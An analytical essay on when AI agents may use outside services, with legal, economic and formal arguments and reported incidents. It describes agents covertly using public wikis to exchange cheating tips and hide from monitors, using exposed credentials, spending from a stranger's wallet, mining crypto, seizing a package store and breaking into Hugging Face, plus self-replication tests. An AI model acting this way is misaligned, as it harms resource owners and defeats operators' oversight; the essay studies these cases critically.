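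The agent is also in a poor position to know whether the university loses anything. It can measure how busy the machine is, but it can't tell why the university keeps it, what private files it holds or who else has found it. The university can answer most of these questions, so asking for permission is also a way to find out whether the use is harmless. But an agent has a reason not to ask if its reward improves with every extra batch of models.

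A shadow price would not solve this, even if it were set with perfect information about costs. The price of a use that costs the owner nothing would be zero, so the agent would learn to use the university's machine whenever that saved it a deduction. An operator that wants its agent to respect the owner's decision has to reward or restrict the agent based on whether the owner agreed, separately from any charge for cost.

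## What the provider has permitted

The transport office in the bus task built its API so that other people's programs could fetch bus positions. It has clearly agreed to automated requests, but perhaps not to 8,760 of them in half an hour. An agent that checks only whether a service is "open" will miss this difference, because the word has four meanings and a service can be open in some senses but not others.

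### Four meanings of "open"

A service is reachable if it answers the agent's requests, but it is open to the public only if the provider wants strangers to use it. Even then, the provider may allow it only for certain purposes, or allow a few uses but not thousands.

| Use | Reachable | Open to the public | Offered for this purpose | Offered in this quantity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Installing 200 packages from a public registry | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
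| Keeping a company's private files on Maven Central | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Sending the transport office 8,760 requests in half an hour | Yes | Yes | Yes | Doubtful |
| Opening a second free cloud account | Yes | Yes | Usually | No |
| Fitting models on the university's computer that has no password | Yes | No | No | No |

An agent can fill in only the first column by trying a service. A successful request shows only that the service is reachable, since the university's computer responds as readily as the registry does. The other columns depend on what the provider wants, and a reward for passing tests gives the agent no information about that.

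Permission can also exist without access, as it does for users who kept within Sonatype's limits but share a blocked address.

The burden of automated requests is hard to judge from their total number. Hale (2026), in *OpenAI agents allegedly scanned a UN data hub over 16,000 times*, reported an allegation covering three months. Spread evenly, that would be about 175 scans a day, or one every eight minutes, a far lower rate than the loop in the bus task. The same number could burden the hub if the scans came in a few bursts. If they probed the hub for weaknesses instead of reading its data, their purpose would be objectionable regardless of their number.

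### Terms, rate limits and robots.txt

Most providers state the permitted purposes only in their terms of service. People rarely read these because they are long, but an agent can read them in seconds. However, the terms may run to ten thousand tokens, and if training penalizes token use and doesn't reward compliance, reading them lowers the agent's score.

A rate limit is a maximum number of requests in a given time. A server typically answers any excess with the status code 429, "Too Many Requests", and may include how long to wait. The limit marks how much the provider will serve to one user before it protects itself, so use below that level is not necessarily welcome. For example, a limit of ten requests a second, set to stop sudden overloads, would let one program send 864,000 requests a day. A user who spreads a job over many addresses can keep each one below the limit, but the provider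 has still offered that user only one user's share.

Many websites also publish a robots.txt file, which lists the pages that automated programs should leave alone. Martijn Koster proposed this convention in 1994, and the Internet Engineering Task Force published a formal version, RFC 9309, in 2022. According to the standard, the rules "are not a form of access authorization", so a page's absence from the list does not by itself permit every use of that page. The standard concerns crawlers, programs that work through sites on their own, so it is less clear how it applies to an agent that fetches a single page at a person's request. An agent that collects a year of records in a loop looks much more like a crawler.

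Unlike rate limits, limits on free accounts restrict how much one person may have in total. A direct refusal, such as a block or a letter, is stronger evidence of what the provider permits than any of these general notices, because the provider has considered that particular user.

Small sites often publish no rules. Requiring explicit permission for every visit to such a site would make the web unusable, and the requests would bother most owners more than the visits. An agent can reasonably assume that it may do what the site's ordinary visitors do, at something like their pace. The further a use departs from that, the weaker this assumption is and the more reason the agent has to ask the owner or go elsewhere.

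### Opening a second free account

Suppose the cloud company in the bus task allows one free account per person. The agent has used up the allowance and has another hundred models to fit. The sign-up form accepts a second email address, and the company has idle machines. The company also invites the public to sign up, and fitting models is a normal use of a trial. The agent still lacks permission to open a second account, because the company offers each person only one.

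A per-person limit on free use applies to the operator, since the agent is not a person with its own allowance. GitHub's terms of service, for example, have long allowed one free account per person or legal entity and required a human to create it, though the same person may also set up an account for running automated jobs. Under terms like these, an agent that registers by itself breaks the rules even if it creates only one account.

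Accounts are harder to count during training. An agent has no record of other attempts, so when it opens an account, it may have every reason to think that account is the first. In a run of 64,000 attempts, the operator could end up with thousands of such accounts. The operator therefore has to keep the count or forbid sign-ups altogether.

Some second accounts are fine. If the company allows one account per project and the operator has started a real second project, the offer covers a new account, but not if the agent has merely renamed the first project. The company may also allow an extra account if someone asks.

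A company that knows about duplicate accounts and leaves them alone may well be tolerating them. But if it can't tell a returning user from a new one, its choice not to demand a payment card doesn't show that it accepts duplicates. The mining groups that opened accounts by the thousand relied on companies being unable to tell the difference. One test is whether the company would still grant the account if the application stated that the operator already had one. If the agent has to leave that out to succeed, it doesn't have the company's agreement.

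### The German wiki

Letting anyone edit a wiki does little to settle what its provider has permitted, as the conduct of OpenAI's agents showed in 2026. DseWiki, a German-language site about programming, had received about 20 edits in the previous decade, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). A timeline by the software developer Simon Willison begins on 24 May, when agents started posting lists of links there. A moderator noticed and cleaned up on 2 June. From 16 June, the agents made about 13,000 edits in a week. By 19 June, they had detected that somebody was deleting pages and had begun making backup copies. Activity stopped on 22 June, except for a final burst on 1 and 2 July.

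The public learned of this in September from the Nightingale collective, a group of independent researchers who rebuilt the deleted pages from the wiki's edit history. *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026) reports their finding that the agents had used the wiki as a message board to exchange tips on cheating in the tasks OpenAI had set them and on hiding their behaviour from human monitors. The collective attributed more than 15,000 edits to agents, and about half the accounts had names that referred to OpenAI. The activity ended abruptly after visits linked to known OpenAI web addresses, so the researchers inferred that staff had discovered the agents and stopped them. The evidence for that inference is circumstantial, but OpenAI confirmed the incident itself after Reuters reported it.

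Other investigators then looked for the same traces elsewhere. *OpenAI's rogue agents used at least 10 more sites for unauthorized comms*, a Reuters report in The Standard, compares six sets of findings. Andrew Yoon of the nonprofit CivAI counted 18 further sites, and Sydney Von Arx of the Nightingale group counted 23. The sites included a chemistry wiki that a Massachusetts schoolteacher set up in 2008, the personal websites of two Polish tech workers, services for storing text, and link shorteners run by the University of Toronto and Vanderbilt University.

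Investigators identified many of these sites by finding text, usernames or notes on obscure questions, such as the prevalence of cancer in Iowa, that matched those on the German wiki. Some investigators traced messages to Microsoft's cloud, which OpenAI sometimes uses. That is weak evidence on its own because Microsoft has many other customers, but the matching text is stronger evidence. Reuters could not verify every site, though all the investigators it spoke to said there were more than ten.

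OpenAI has not publicly explained why its agents did this. The researchers' best guess is that OpenAI had given them hard research questions and allowed them to read the web but not to post. A stranger's wiki then gave the agents a place to keep text where other agents could find it, which their own environment lacked. If so, the agents had permission from neither side, because OpenAI had barred them from posting and DseWiki had invited people to write about programming.

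Storage cost almost nothing, since thousands of short pages fit easily on any disk. But DseWiki's operator spent hours cleaning up, according to Helmut Leitner, a retired software developer who hosts six of the affected wikis. Leitner thought it wrong to blame the AI and held the people and organisations behind it responsible.

In its public reply, OpenAI called the "wiki incident" a case of misalignment, a failure to follow human intentions, and said the industry had no standard for disclosing such cases. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* contrasts such behaviour with cybersecurity incidents like its agents' intrusion into the AI platform Hugging Face. Reuters also judged that the activity on the wikis did not amount to hacking and was in some ways closer to spam.

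The distinction is fair, since posting on a public wiki is less serious than breaking into a company. But "misalignment" describes what went wrong on OpenAI's side, and the moderator has to delete the same pages whatever the cause. The classification can also affect whether anyone tells a provider about the problem. Leitner said at first that OpenAI had not contacted him. He received an unsigned email a few hours after Reuters presented its findings to the company, more than two months after the last edits.

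### Image hosts, a chatbot and other people's keys

On 16 September, OpenAI published a framework for reporting misalignment, along with six more cases. ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents* describes a model that ran code to answer a question about the sizes of lakes. The user wanted a source, so the model uploaded its own file to the internet and cited that. The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents* dates this kind of upload to October 2025. It also describes a case from April 2026, in which agents that were supposed to work only with local files had trouble sharing them, and one agent put them on a public host and sent the others a link. File hosts exist to hold files for strangers, so these providers may have had no objection, but the first upload deceived the user and the second broke the operator's rule.

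On 25 September OpenAI said it had notified dozens of outside organisations about its agents' activity. TechSpot's *OpenAI's rogue AI problem grows as more than 100 organizations receive warnings* (2026) puts the number notified by 26 September at over 100. MeriTalk's *OpenAI Notifies Dozens of Third Parties About ‘Misaligned’ AI Model Activity* lists the categories that OpenAI used:

- bypassing access controls
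- using exposed credentials, such as passwords or access keys that somebody had left in public
- entering commands into a service through its input fields or queries
- reaching the internal parts of running software
- "agent spam", meaning posts on other people's sites that may alter information there and need cleaning up

The first four categories concern access, and the fifth concerns purpose. For agent spam, OpenAI gave the example of using public wikis as message boards. None of the categories covers an agent that sends a public service far too many permitted requests, although OpenAI said it would notify providers if its models had impaired a service's availability.

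Agents had also uploaded 53 images from ChatGPT users to image-hosting sites, at unlisted links. *OpenAI’s rogue agents leaked 53 user images and hit US agency sites* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the images came from accounts whose holders let OpenAI train on their data. OpenAI said it had removed account details beforehand and could not link the images back to users. It called the uploads "not an appropriate use of this data" and has had most of the images taken down. The hosts had offered to store pictures, but the users had agreed to training, not to publication. An agent may therefore need the consent of people other than the provider.

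The agents read data from the US Census Bureau with developer keys they had found in public. The bureau publishes the data for everyone and gives keys to developers who register, and OpenAI found no improper access to Census accounts. But a key also lets a provider see who is sending requests and limit each user separately. An agent that uses a stranger's key uses up the stranger's allowance and leaves a false record of who sent the requests. If the agent overloads the service, the provider may cut off the stranger.

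In another case, on 20 September, an agent in training was trying to identify the author of a blog post and sent requests to a public chatbot outside its environment. According to Mediafax's *OpenAI suspendă activitățile de antrenare ale celor mai avansate modele AI*, OpenAI's monitoring detected this about 15 minutes later, but the company took roughly two and a half hours to stop the run. The chatbot's owner pays for the computing behind its answers, so the agent was using another company's machines to pass its own test. Although the owner had opened the chatbot to the public, OpenAI had forbidden its agent to leave the training environment.

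Mint's *OpenAI is going month by month through rogue AI agent activity* reports that OpenAI said "most cases identified so far have been low severity", with little or no sign of meaningful impact. The company also said that a notification did not in itself mean a significant security incident. These are OpenAI's own ratings, from a review it expected to take months. They also measure impact, and using a borrowed key can lack permission even when it has no measurable impact.

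According to *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026), OpenAI's disclosure page listed 19 incidents by mid-October. The company rated two of the latest four critical. In one of these, a model downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data from a government website that had at first refused its request. Its written reasoning included repeated doubts about whether this was ethical. A second AI model, which graded the work, marked some of the resulting answers correct and others incorrect. A grader that checks only the answer can therefore reward an agent for ignoring a refusal.

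In another of the October cases, an agent inferred permission from access. During a test in June, a model found the details of someone else's cryptocurrency wallet in public and spent from it to complete a task. It had considered whether this was allowed, and reasoned that anyone could steal the money at any time and that the funds were "effectively abandoned". The risk of theft showed only that the wallet was accessible. Abandonment would have mattered, but the model had no evidence that the owner had given up the money.

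OpenAI said it has since blocked its models from the live internet during training and evaluation. As long as the block works, it protects providers from agents in training, but it does not by itself teach an agent which services it may use when working for customers.

### What American law counts as access

The main American law on the subject, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) of 1986, makes it illegal to obtain information by accessing a computer without authorisation or by exceeding authorised access. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court read the second part narrowly. A police sergeant in Georgia had looked up a licence plate for money in a police database that he was allowed to use only for police work. The court held, six to three, that he had not exceeded his access, because the statute covers entering parts of a computer that are off limits to the user,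 not using permitted parts for an improper purpose.

The court compared this to asking whether a gate is up or down, but it did not decide whether written terms count as gates or only technical barriers do. Under this reading, the CFAA gives a provider little help when the provider's only complaint is that somebody used a permitted service for the wrong purpose. It would probably give a public wiki's operator little help against an agent that filled the wiki with messages, if the agent's edits went no further than the wiki allowed.

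*hiQ Labs v. LinkedIn* (2022) arose after LinkedIn told hiQ to stop collecting profiles that LinkedIn members had made public. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, thought the CFAA, a computer-crime statute, likely did not ban access to pages that anyone could view without a password. LinkedIn eventually won under its user agreement. The trial judge ruled that hiQ had breached the agreement, and hiQ accepted a $500,000 judgment.

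In *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), the Ninth Circuit held that a company broke the law by continuing to access Facebook after receiving a letter telling it to stay out, even though users had willingly given it their login details. Mondaq's *Authorized By The User, Blocked By The Platform* explains how a trial judge applied this ruling to AI agents in March 2026. Amazon had sued the AI company Perplexity over Comet, a web browser with an agent that can log in to a customer's Amazon account and shop there. Amazon had told Perplexity to stop. The judge found strong evidence of a violation and ordered Perplexity to keep its agent off Amazon's site, but a stay kept the order from taking effect during the appeal.

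On 4 August the Ninth Circuit overturned that order, based on how Comet works, as National Law Review's *When an AI Agent Visits a Website* explains. The browser runs on the customer's computer and communicates with Amazon from there. The agent sends screenshots to Perplexity, whose servers send back instructions for the next step. Since Perplexity's servers never contacted Amazon's, the court concluded on the evidence so far that the customer was the one accessing Amazon, with the agent's help. The judges described the agent as "a tool, not a person", according to Mondaq's *Who’s Really At The Keyboard?* (2026).

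The court found that Amazon was unlikely to show that Perplexity had accessed Amazon's computers at all, so Perplexity's lack of permission did not decide the matter. The court therefore did not hold that a customer's permission overrides a platform's refusal. Amazon can still bring claims under contract or tort law. MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports that the Ninth Circuit left its ruling in place on 10 September. The case goes back to the trial court.

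This would do little to help an operator training the agent in the bus task, because no customer is using a browser and the operator's own machines contact the transport office and the cloud company directly. If the agent is a tool, the natural person to hold responsible for its access is whoever set it running.

### When the user agrees and the platform objects

The Amazon dispute raises an economic question about who should decide whether an agent can access a platform. *Delegation Rights* compares three arrangements: the platform decides, the user decides, or an agent gains protected access by meeting set conditions. The paper's model is more general, but a small invented example shows the main trade-off.

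Suppose it would cost a user and an agent company $6 to adapt an agent to one platform, and the result would be worth $10. If the platform can block the agent at any time, it can wait until they have spent the money and then demand half of the $10 for access. That would leave them with $5, less than they spent. Since they can foresee this, they never start, and the $4 gain is lost. Economists call this the hold-up problem.

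If the user has an unconditional right to bring an agent, the project goes ahead. But suppose the agent imposes costs of 5 on the platform and its other users, which the agent company could prevent by spending 2 on slower and safer requests. The company gains nothing from spending the 2, so it doesn't, and the project produces a total loss of 1. If access depends on taking those precautions, the company spends the 2, and the project produces a total gain of 2.

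The platform's case is strongest when automated use threatens security, privacy or capacity, and weaker when the platform mainly wants to protect its business. According to The Indian Express' *Amazon loses US court ban on Perplexity's AI shopping tools*, Perplexity says Amazon objects because agents don't look at advertisements, while Amazon cites security risks in its lawsuit. Both can be true, and an outsider can't easily tell which reason was decisive. If access were conditional, the platform would have to identify a condition that the agent had failed to meet.

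The proposed right covers only what a user may already do in an existing account. It would not let an agent open a second free account, because the user has no right to open one. The conditions include the user's explicit authorisation, a way to withdraw it, records for later inspection and respect for rate limits. The arrangement assumes that somebody can check these conditions reliably and impartially. The paper's simulations illustrate how that could work but do not estimate the effects in any real dispute.

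### Whether payment can replace permission

The cloud company will let the agent fit another hundred models if the agent's operator moves to a paid plan. Payment brings permission here because the company set the price and accepted the money. Nobody at DseWiki had offered to sell space for messages. If OpenAI had paid the wiki's operator fairly for the hours of cleaning, it would have compensated for a loss but still not had consent.

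Guido Calabresi and Douglas Melamed drew this distinction for law in *Property Rules, Liability Rules, and Inalienability* (1972). Under a property rule, anyone who wants something must buy it from the owner at a price the owner accepts. Under a liability rule, they may take it and pay an amount set by a court or other outsider. A shadow price resembles a liability rule, except that the owner receives no payment. Liability rules are useful when asking is impractical, for example when a factory's smoke reaches thousands of homes. The operator in the bus task does not have that excuse, because asking one cloud company is easy.

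A charge can also change how people understand a rule. *A Fine Is a Price* (Gneezy and Rustichini, 2000) reports a test of this at ten private day-care centres in Haifa, Israel, where parents sometimes came late and a teacher had to stay with the children. After the centres had been observed for four weeks, six of them introduced a fine of 10 shekels, about $3, for parents who were more than ten minutes late. Late pick-ups at those six roughly doubled over the following weeks. When the centres dropped the fine after twelve weeks, parents kept coming late at the higher rate. There was no such change at the four centres without a fine.

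Gneezy and Rustichini offered two explanations. Before the fine, parents may have seen the teacher's extra time as a favour they should not abuse, and the fine made it look like a service they could buy. Or they may have been unsure how the centre would react to lateness and learned from the fine that the worst consequence was small. The study covered only ten centres and one low fine, and a fine of 500 shekels would probably have made most parents arrive on time.

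The first explanation doesn't carry over easily to an agent that learns only from reward. In the formula for the bus task, a new charge on outside use makes that use less attractive, and the agent has no feeling of obligation for the charge to displace. But language models learn from human writing before they learn from reward, and the reasoning of OpenAI's models did include the question of whether they had permission. A small charge might weaken such hesitation, as the fine seems to have weakened the parents'. No experiment on agents appears to have tested this. The effect on the operator's staff is easier to imagine, because an engineer who sees a deduction for second accounts may take it to mean that the company has decided to tolerate them.

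Even without any such effect, a deduction from the reward deters the agent only if it exceeds what the agent gains by breaking the rule. Suppose passing the hidden tests earns a reward of 1, and a second free account raises the agent's chance of passing from 60 to 80 per cent. The account adds 0.2 to the average reward, so the agent learns to open one if the deduction is 0.1 and to avoid it if the deduction is 0.3. This assumes that the environment detects every such account. If it detects one in five, a deduction of 0.3 lowers the average reward by only 0.06, and the agent still gains 0.14. The deduction would have to exceed 1, the full reward for passing, before the agent did better by obeying.

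Giving no reward to attempts caught with a second account doesn't solve this either. If the environment caught one in five of these accounts, attempts that open one would still earn 0.64 on average, compared with 0.60 for those that don't. Better detection helps more than a larger penalty, since the advantage disappears once the environment catches more than one account in four. An environment that detects a sign-up as it happens can block it.

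## When use becomes acquisition

Suppose the cloud company allows the agent in the bus task to fit its models on one free account. Nine hours later the tests pass, and the account still works. If the agent closes the account, it has only used the company's machines. If it leaves the account open and saves the password where agents in later attempts can read it, the operator's agents have a second computer for any later task.

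### Five marks of acquisition

Five marks help to show when the use of a resource has become acquisition:

- The resource stays available after the task.
- The agent can direct it, in the sense of deciding what it does.
- It can serve many ends.
- Other people can't use it, or can use less of it, while the agent has it.
- It exceeds what the task needs.

| Resource | Stays available | Agent directs it | Many ends | Keeps others out | Exceeds the need |
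|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One hour of bus positions | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
| A local copy of 200 packages | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Slightly, if some go unused |
| A free account, closed after nine hours | No | Yes | Yes, for nine hours | Yes, for nine hours | No |
| The same account, left open | Yes | Yes | Yes | Only when in use | Yes |
| Fifty open accounts | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, if all run at once | Yes, by a wide margin |

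Use becomes acquisition only if the agent controls the resource and the resource lasts or has other uses. Whether anyone has reason to object depends more on exclusion, excess, loss and permission. Counting the marks would be a mistake, because the local copy of packages has at least three of them, yet it harms nobody and even spares the registry later downloads.

An account either still works when the task ends or it doesn't, although one that expires the next morning matters less than one with no end date. The other marks of acquisition are matters of degree. An agent may control only the words of a search query, or every program that a machine runs. What it obtains may have few uses, like a file of bus positions, or nearly unlimited ones, like money. How much an agent's use keeps others out depends on how busy the service is.

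Excess is the hardest to judge because nobody knows in advance how many models it will take to pass the tests. One workable standard is how much the operator would have bought at full price. If the operator would have paid for nine hours of fitting but never for fifty machines standing by, the standby machines are probably excess.

An agent can end up with a lasting resource it has no use for, such as an open account. Closing the account takes one more tool call, which lowers the reward a little. If the hidden tests cover only the forecasts, an attempt that leaves the account open scores slightly better than one that closes it, so training discourages closing accounts. The operator can correct this by checking, when it scores the attempt, for leftover accounts and jobs that are still running, or by shutting them down itself.

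### Power as the ability to reach many goals

Alexander Turner and colleagues gave a formal account of what makes a resource worth having in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021). They take a range of possible goals, ask how well the agent could do from its present situation if it pursued each goal as well as possible, and average the answers. In their notation, the power of a situation *s* is

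POWER(*s*) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V\*(*s*) − R(*s*)]

R is the reward that a goal assigns to each situation, and V\*(*s*) is the largest total reward obtainable from *s* onwards under that goal. Subtracting R(*s*) removes the reward for being in *s* itself. E is the average over the range of goals. The number γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count, and the fraction in front turns the total into an average per step.

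A simpler version uses the chance of success instead of total reward. Suppose the bus task is finished and the agent will next get one of five jobs, each equally likely. The table gives its best chance of completing each job with different resources. The figures are invented.

| Next job | Own computer | After one more API request | With a year of bus data | With a standing cloud account |
|---|---|---|---|---|
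| Forecast bus delays | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| Translate a library catalogue | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| Train a program to sort photographs | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.70 |
| Search for a large prime number | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.60 |
| Keep a website running for a month | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.70 |
| Average | 0.30 | 0.302 | 0.36 | 0.70 |

A single API query barely changes the average. The standing account more than doubles it because the account helps with every job. The year of data helps a great deal with one job but not with the others. Collecting that data may have delayed many passengers' queries, so a use can greatly inconvenience other people while giving the agent little power.

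The result depends on the range of goals. At a company where every job is a bus forecast, the year of data would be worth more than the account (0.90 against 0.80). The measure also doesn't account for how the agent got the resource. A stolen account raises the average to 0.70, and so does one the operator pays for. Formal power therefore covers lasting availability, control and breadth of use, but not exclusion, excess or permission.

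Turner and colleagues also proved that, in environments with certain symmetries, keeping options open is best under most goals. Suppose closing the account leads to one final outcome, while keeping it leaves three others within reach. If a goal assigns each of the four outcomes a value at random from the same distribution, the best outcome will require keeping the account three times in four.

The theorem concerns the best possible behaviour for a goal, which training doesn't always produce. Training also doesn't draw goals at random. In the bus task, for example, the reward is the same for all four outcomes once the tests have passed, apart from the small deduction for closing the account. The theorem helps explain why agents with many kinds of goals would seek resources with many uses, but it doesn't predict what a particular trained agent will do with an account.

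### Mining on the operator's own machines

The ROME agent, which mined cryptocurrency during its training, is a documented case of an agent using computing power for a purpose nobody had set. According to *Let It Flow*, the team training ROME was alerted early one morning, when Alibaba Cloud's firewall reported a burst of violations from the training servers. They included attempts to reach parts of the internal network and traffic consistent with mining. The team first suspected a faulty network setting or an outside intruder, but the violations recurred at irregular intervals over several runs. When the team compared the times of the alerts with its training records, it found that the suspicious traffic consistently coincided with episodes in which the agent was calling tools and running code. The logs showed the agent starting the steps that led to the traffic.

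The agent had also opened a connection that could have let an outsider control a cloud machine. The mining diverted graphics processors (GPUs) from training AI models and raised the operator's costs. None of this was in the task instructions or necessary to complete the tasks.

*Let It Flow* calls these behaviours "instrumental side effects" of autonomous tool use under reinforcement learning. The two terms don't fit together well, because something instrumental helps to reach a goal, while a side effect is incidental to it. Mining didn't help with the tasks, so it was instrumental only if the agent had some further use for the coins, and the account mentions none.

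At least four explanations fit what the team reported:

- **A plan to gain means.** The agent mined because money is useful for almost any goal. Its written reasoning should then mention some use for the coins, or it should have tried to keep access to them.
- **Accidental reinforcement.** The agent tried mining by chance in an attempt that went on to pass, and the reward for the whole attempt strengthened every step in it. Mining should then have become more common as training went on.
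- **Imitation.** Language models learn from text that includes many accounts of people mining on borrowed machines, and a task involving a server could have prompted the agent to continue in the same vein.
- **Contaminated materials.** The team drew its programming tasks from more than 20,000 public code repositories. If one contained a hidden miner, the agent could have started it by running an ordinary installation command. The alerts should then cluster in tasks that share the same files.

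The team found no clear pattern over time across its runs, which is weak evidence against steady reinforcement. The logs are evidence against the contamination theory if they show the agent writing or choosing the mining program itself, but not if they show only that it ran a command and mining followed. The account doesn't include a transcript of any episode, the number of episodes, or the amount of GPU time used. From the team's statistical analysis of its logs, the account includes only the categories of unsafe behaviour the team drew up.

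The mining itself used the operator's own computing capacity, not a stranger's, so the case is weak evidence about outside services. It is also doubtful that the agent acquired anything. The GPUs would have gone to other work when the episode ended. Coins last and can buy nearly anything, but they belong to whoever holds the key to the wallet, and the account doesn't say who that was. The team later trained the model on examples in which an agent passes up an unsafe shortcut, such as changing a protected system file.

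### A package store that became a message board

A much better documented case involved a service that OpenAI's agents shared in the summer of 2026. OpenAI ran its own package store, using software called Artifactory, so that agents in training and testing could install packages without contacting public registries.

OpenAI traces the first message to 12 May. An agent in training needed a file it couldn't reach, guessed that an agent elsewhere might have it, and left a note in the store: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" Other agents found such notes and added their own. They used the login details OpenAI had given them for installing packages, and at first they didn't have to break into anything.

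By late June agents had gained administrator access to the store, and on 4 July their heavy use made it unavailable. OpenAI replaced it with an empty one and resumed its cybersecurity tests on 7 July. The next day agents started a message board in the new store.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and the AI safety organisation Redwood Research sent three people to OpenAI's offices to examine what followed. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, had sent more than 70,000 messages and files by 13 July. When OpenAI copied the relevant part of the software store a week later, agents had filled much of it with their own material. It held about 20 million entries, of which some 1.2 million were pieces of messages and files. In a first inspection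 of a sample of the rest, fewer than 5 per cent looked like the product of ordinary package use.

The board outlasted the agents that used it. The agent that created it handed its notes to another agent with the same task and a larger budget. On 19 July, agents running a different model found keys and code that earlier agents had left in the store, and used them to regain administrator access. No single agent had to keep anything for the access to last. An operator who checked only what each agent held at the end of its attempt would have missed this, so operators also need to check what remains in the places their agents share.

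The agents also used strangers' resources. From 9 to 13 July they stored files in a user's account on an outside storage platform, using publicly exposed login details. OpenAI found no other effect on the platform. They also took over a container (a walled-off working area on a shared computer) that a customer of the cloud company Modal rented for a public application that required no password. Agents ran their own programs there and sent requests to other services through it. Modal said its own platform remained secure, so the intrusion affected its customer, who would also have to pay for any extra machine time. Agents used these and other means to break into the AI platform Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July.

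All five marks apply to the container. It stayed available from one agent to the next, it ran whatever they chose, and it served purposes from research to file transfer. Programs running there took capacity that the customer had rented for something else. OpenAI had set these tests for agents without open internet access, so the tests did not require the use of a stranger's computer.

The agents developed something like property rules among themselves. An agent could declare itself the owner of a shared item, ask others to hold off, or veto a plan. When the owner of a stored file stopped responding, another agent announced a countdown and waited for objections before replacing the file. But these rules did not protect the people who owned the machines. In a case that METR paraphrases, an agent found credentials for an outside cloud service, noted that no hold on the board covered them, and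 seems to have concluded that it was free to see what they gave access to.

### Two readings of why the agents took outside means

On one reading, the agents took outside resources only to score well on the task at hand. Each had to break into a target program through one particular flaw, which was impossible for some targets. OpenAI reports that 198 of the 898 tasks in the test (22 per cent) have never been solved by any model. Those tasks made up 93 per cent of the ones that agents discussed on the board.

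METR's findings on motive also support this reading. METR used an AI model to tag the motives in the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack on Hugging Face during the busiest hour, and an agent could have several.

| Apparent reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scoring program, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions, or records of other agents' attempts | 89 |
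| Shared infrastructure or credentials more generally | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the target program | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The scoring program was the main motive for about 60 of the 100, and solutions or records were the main motive for about 30. One of the leading agents hoped that Hugging Face's machines were connected to the test targets. It appeared to lose interest when others found no connection, which is consistent with wanting the machines only for the test. But its transcript ends soon afterwards, so it may have run out of budget instead.

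On the other reading, the habit of taking resources is what matters, whatever the motive. Two thirds of the tagged agents wanted infrastructure or credentials in general. Many worked on things that could not improve their own scores. Some risked failing their own tasks in experiments that would give other agents information, and some reasoned that general capabilities would be useful to their "peer community", in METR's paraphrase.

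The habit also seems to have started before the tests. OpenAI found that probing outside the permitted area had become more common during one of the training runs that produced the main model. In one training task, an agent had to publish a post with a particular time on it, but the website offered no way to set the time. The agent gained full control of the computer, changed the time and received a positive reward, which reinforced going outside the permitted area.

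The agents did more than they needed to, even to cheat on the test. Within hours, they had worked out how to calculate the answers without exploiting the targets. They did not submit those answers because they believed that the scorer would read their transcripts and reject an answer obtained in the wrong way. According to METR, OpenAI's scorer made no such check, so submitting the calculated answers would have worked. Hundreds of agents broke into another company's systems because of this mistaken belief. Limiting an agent to "whatever the task needs" is therefore a weak safeguard when the agent decides for itself what the task needs.

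The two readings are compatible. Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis concerns agents that want resources as a means to another goal, so it is consistent with the finding that these agents wanted a good score. The evidence best fits a learned habit of searching more widely for means when a task is difficult, whatever the task. The motive makes no difference to the owner of the rented container, but it matters for prevention. If only impossible tasks provoke the behaviour, removing them would end it, whereas a general habit would reappear in the next difficult job.

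Four experiments could help to separate the readings.

| Experiment | Expected if means serve only the task | Expected if taking means is a habit |
|---|---|---|
| Give agents tasks they can solve, with outside means in reach | They rarely use the outside means | Some collect them anyway |
| Let an agent pass its task with most of its budget left | It stops, and any outside access goes unused | It keeps or extends the access |
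| Tell agents truthfully how the scorer works | They lose interest in investigating it | They find other reasons to gain access |
| Show an agent credentials that could help only with other tasks | It leaves them alone | It saves or shares them |

The 93 per cent figure is close to a result for the first experiment and favours the task-bound reading. But agents with solvable tasks may also have finished sooner and had less time to find the board. OpenAI found that agents allowed to reason for longer were more likely to join it, so a fair comparison would give both groups the same time.

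A weakness in METR's evidence is that GPT-5.6 Sol, which did much of the analysis, was also one of the two models in the incident, accounting for about 5 per cent of the agents. METR found that the model often adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript it was reading, and the investigators had no time to check the motive tags closely.

The investigation also left out how the behaviour arose in training and whether agents would have done worse in other circumstances, the questions on which the readings differ most. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants future investigations to cover both and to establish whether a developer's remedies address the causes. One of the investigators, writing in a personal capacity in Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, called the attack "a major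 warning shot". That judgement of its seriousness is compatible with either reading.

### Whether agents can obtain computing

An agent's inclination to acquire resources matters only if it is able to acquire them. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests this ability when it assesses whether an AI system could copy itself and keep running without human help. Its RepliBench tests, published in April 2025, contain 86 tasks in 20 groups. The tasks cover obtaining money and computing power, copying a model's files, installing the copy on a new machine and keeping it running there.

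The best of the five models tested, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored above 50 per cent in 15 of the 20 groups, and in 9 on the hardest versions. The models could start machines at cloud companies but had trouble with identity checks and setting up copies that would keep running. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 put the best models' success rate on self-replication tests at about 60 per cent, up from about 5 per cent in 2023. AISI still thought a real attempt was unlikely to succeed. Both sets of results predate the models in the July incident.

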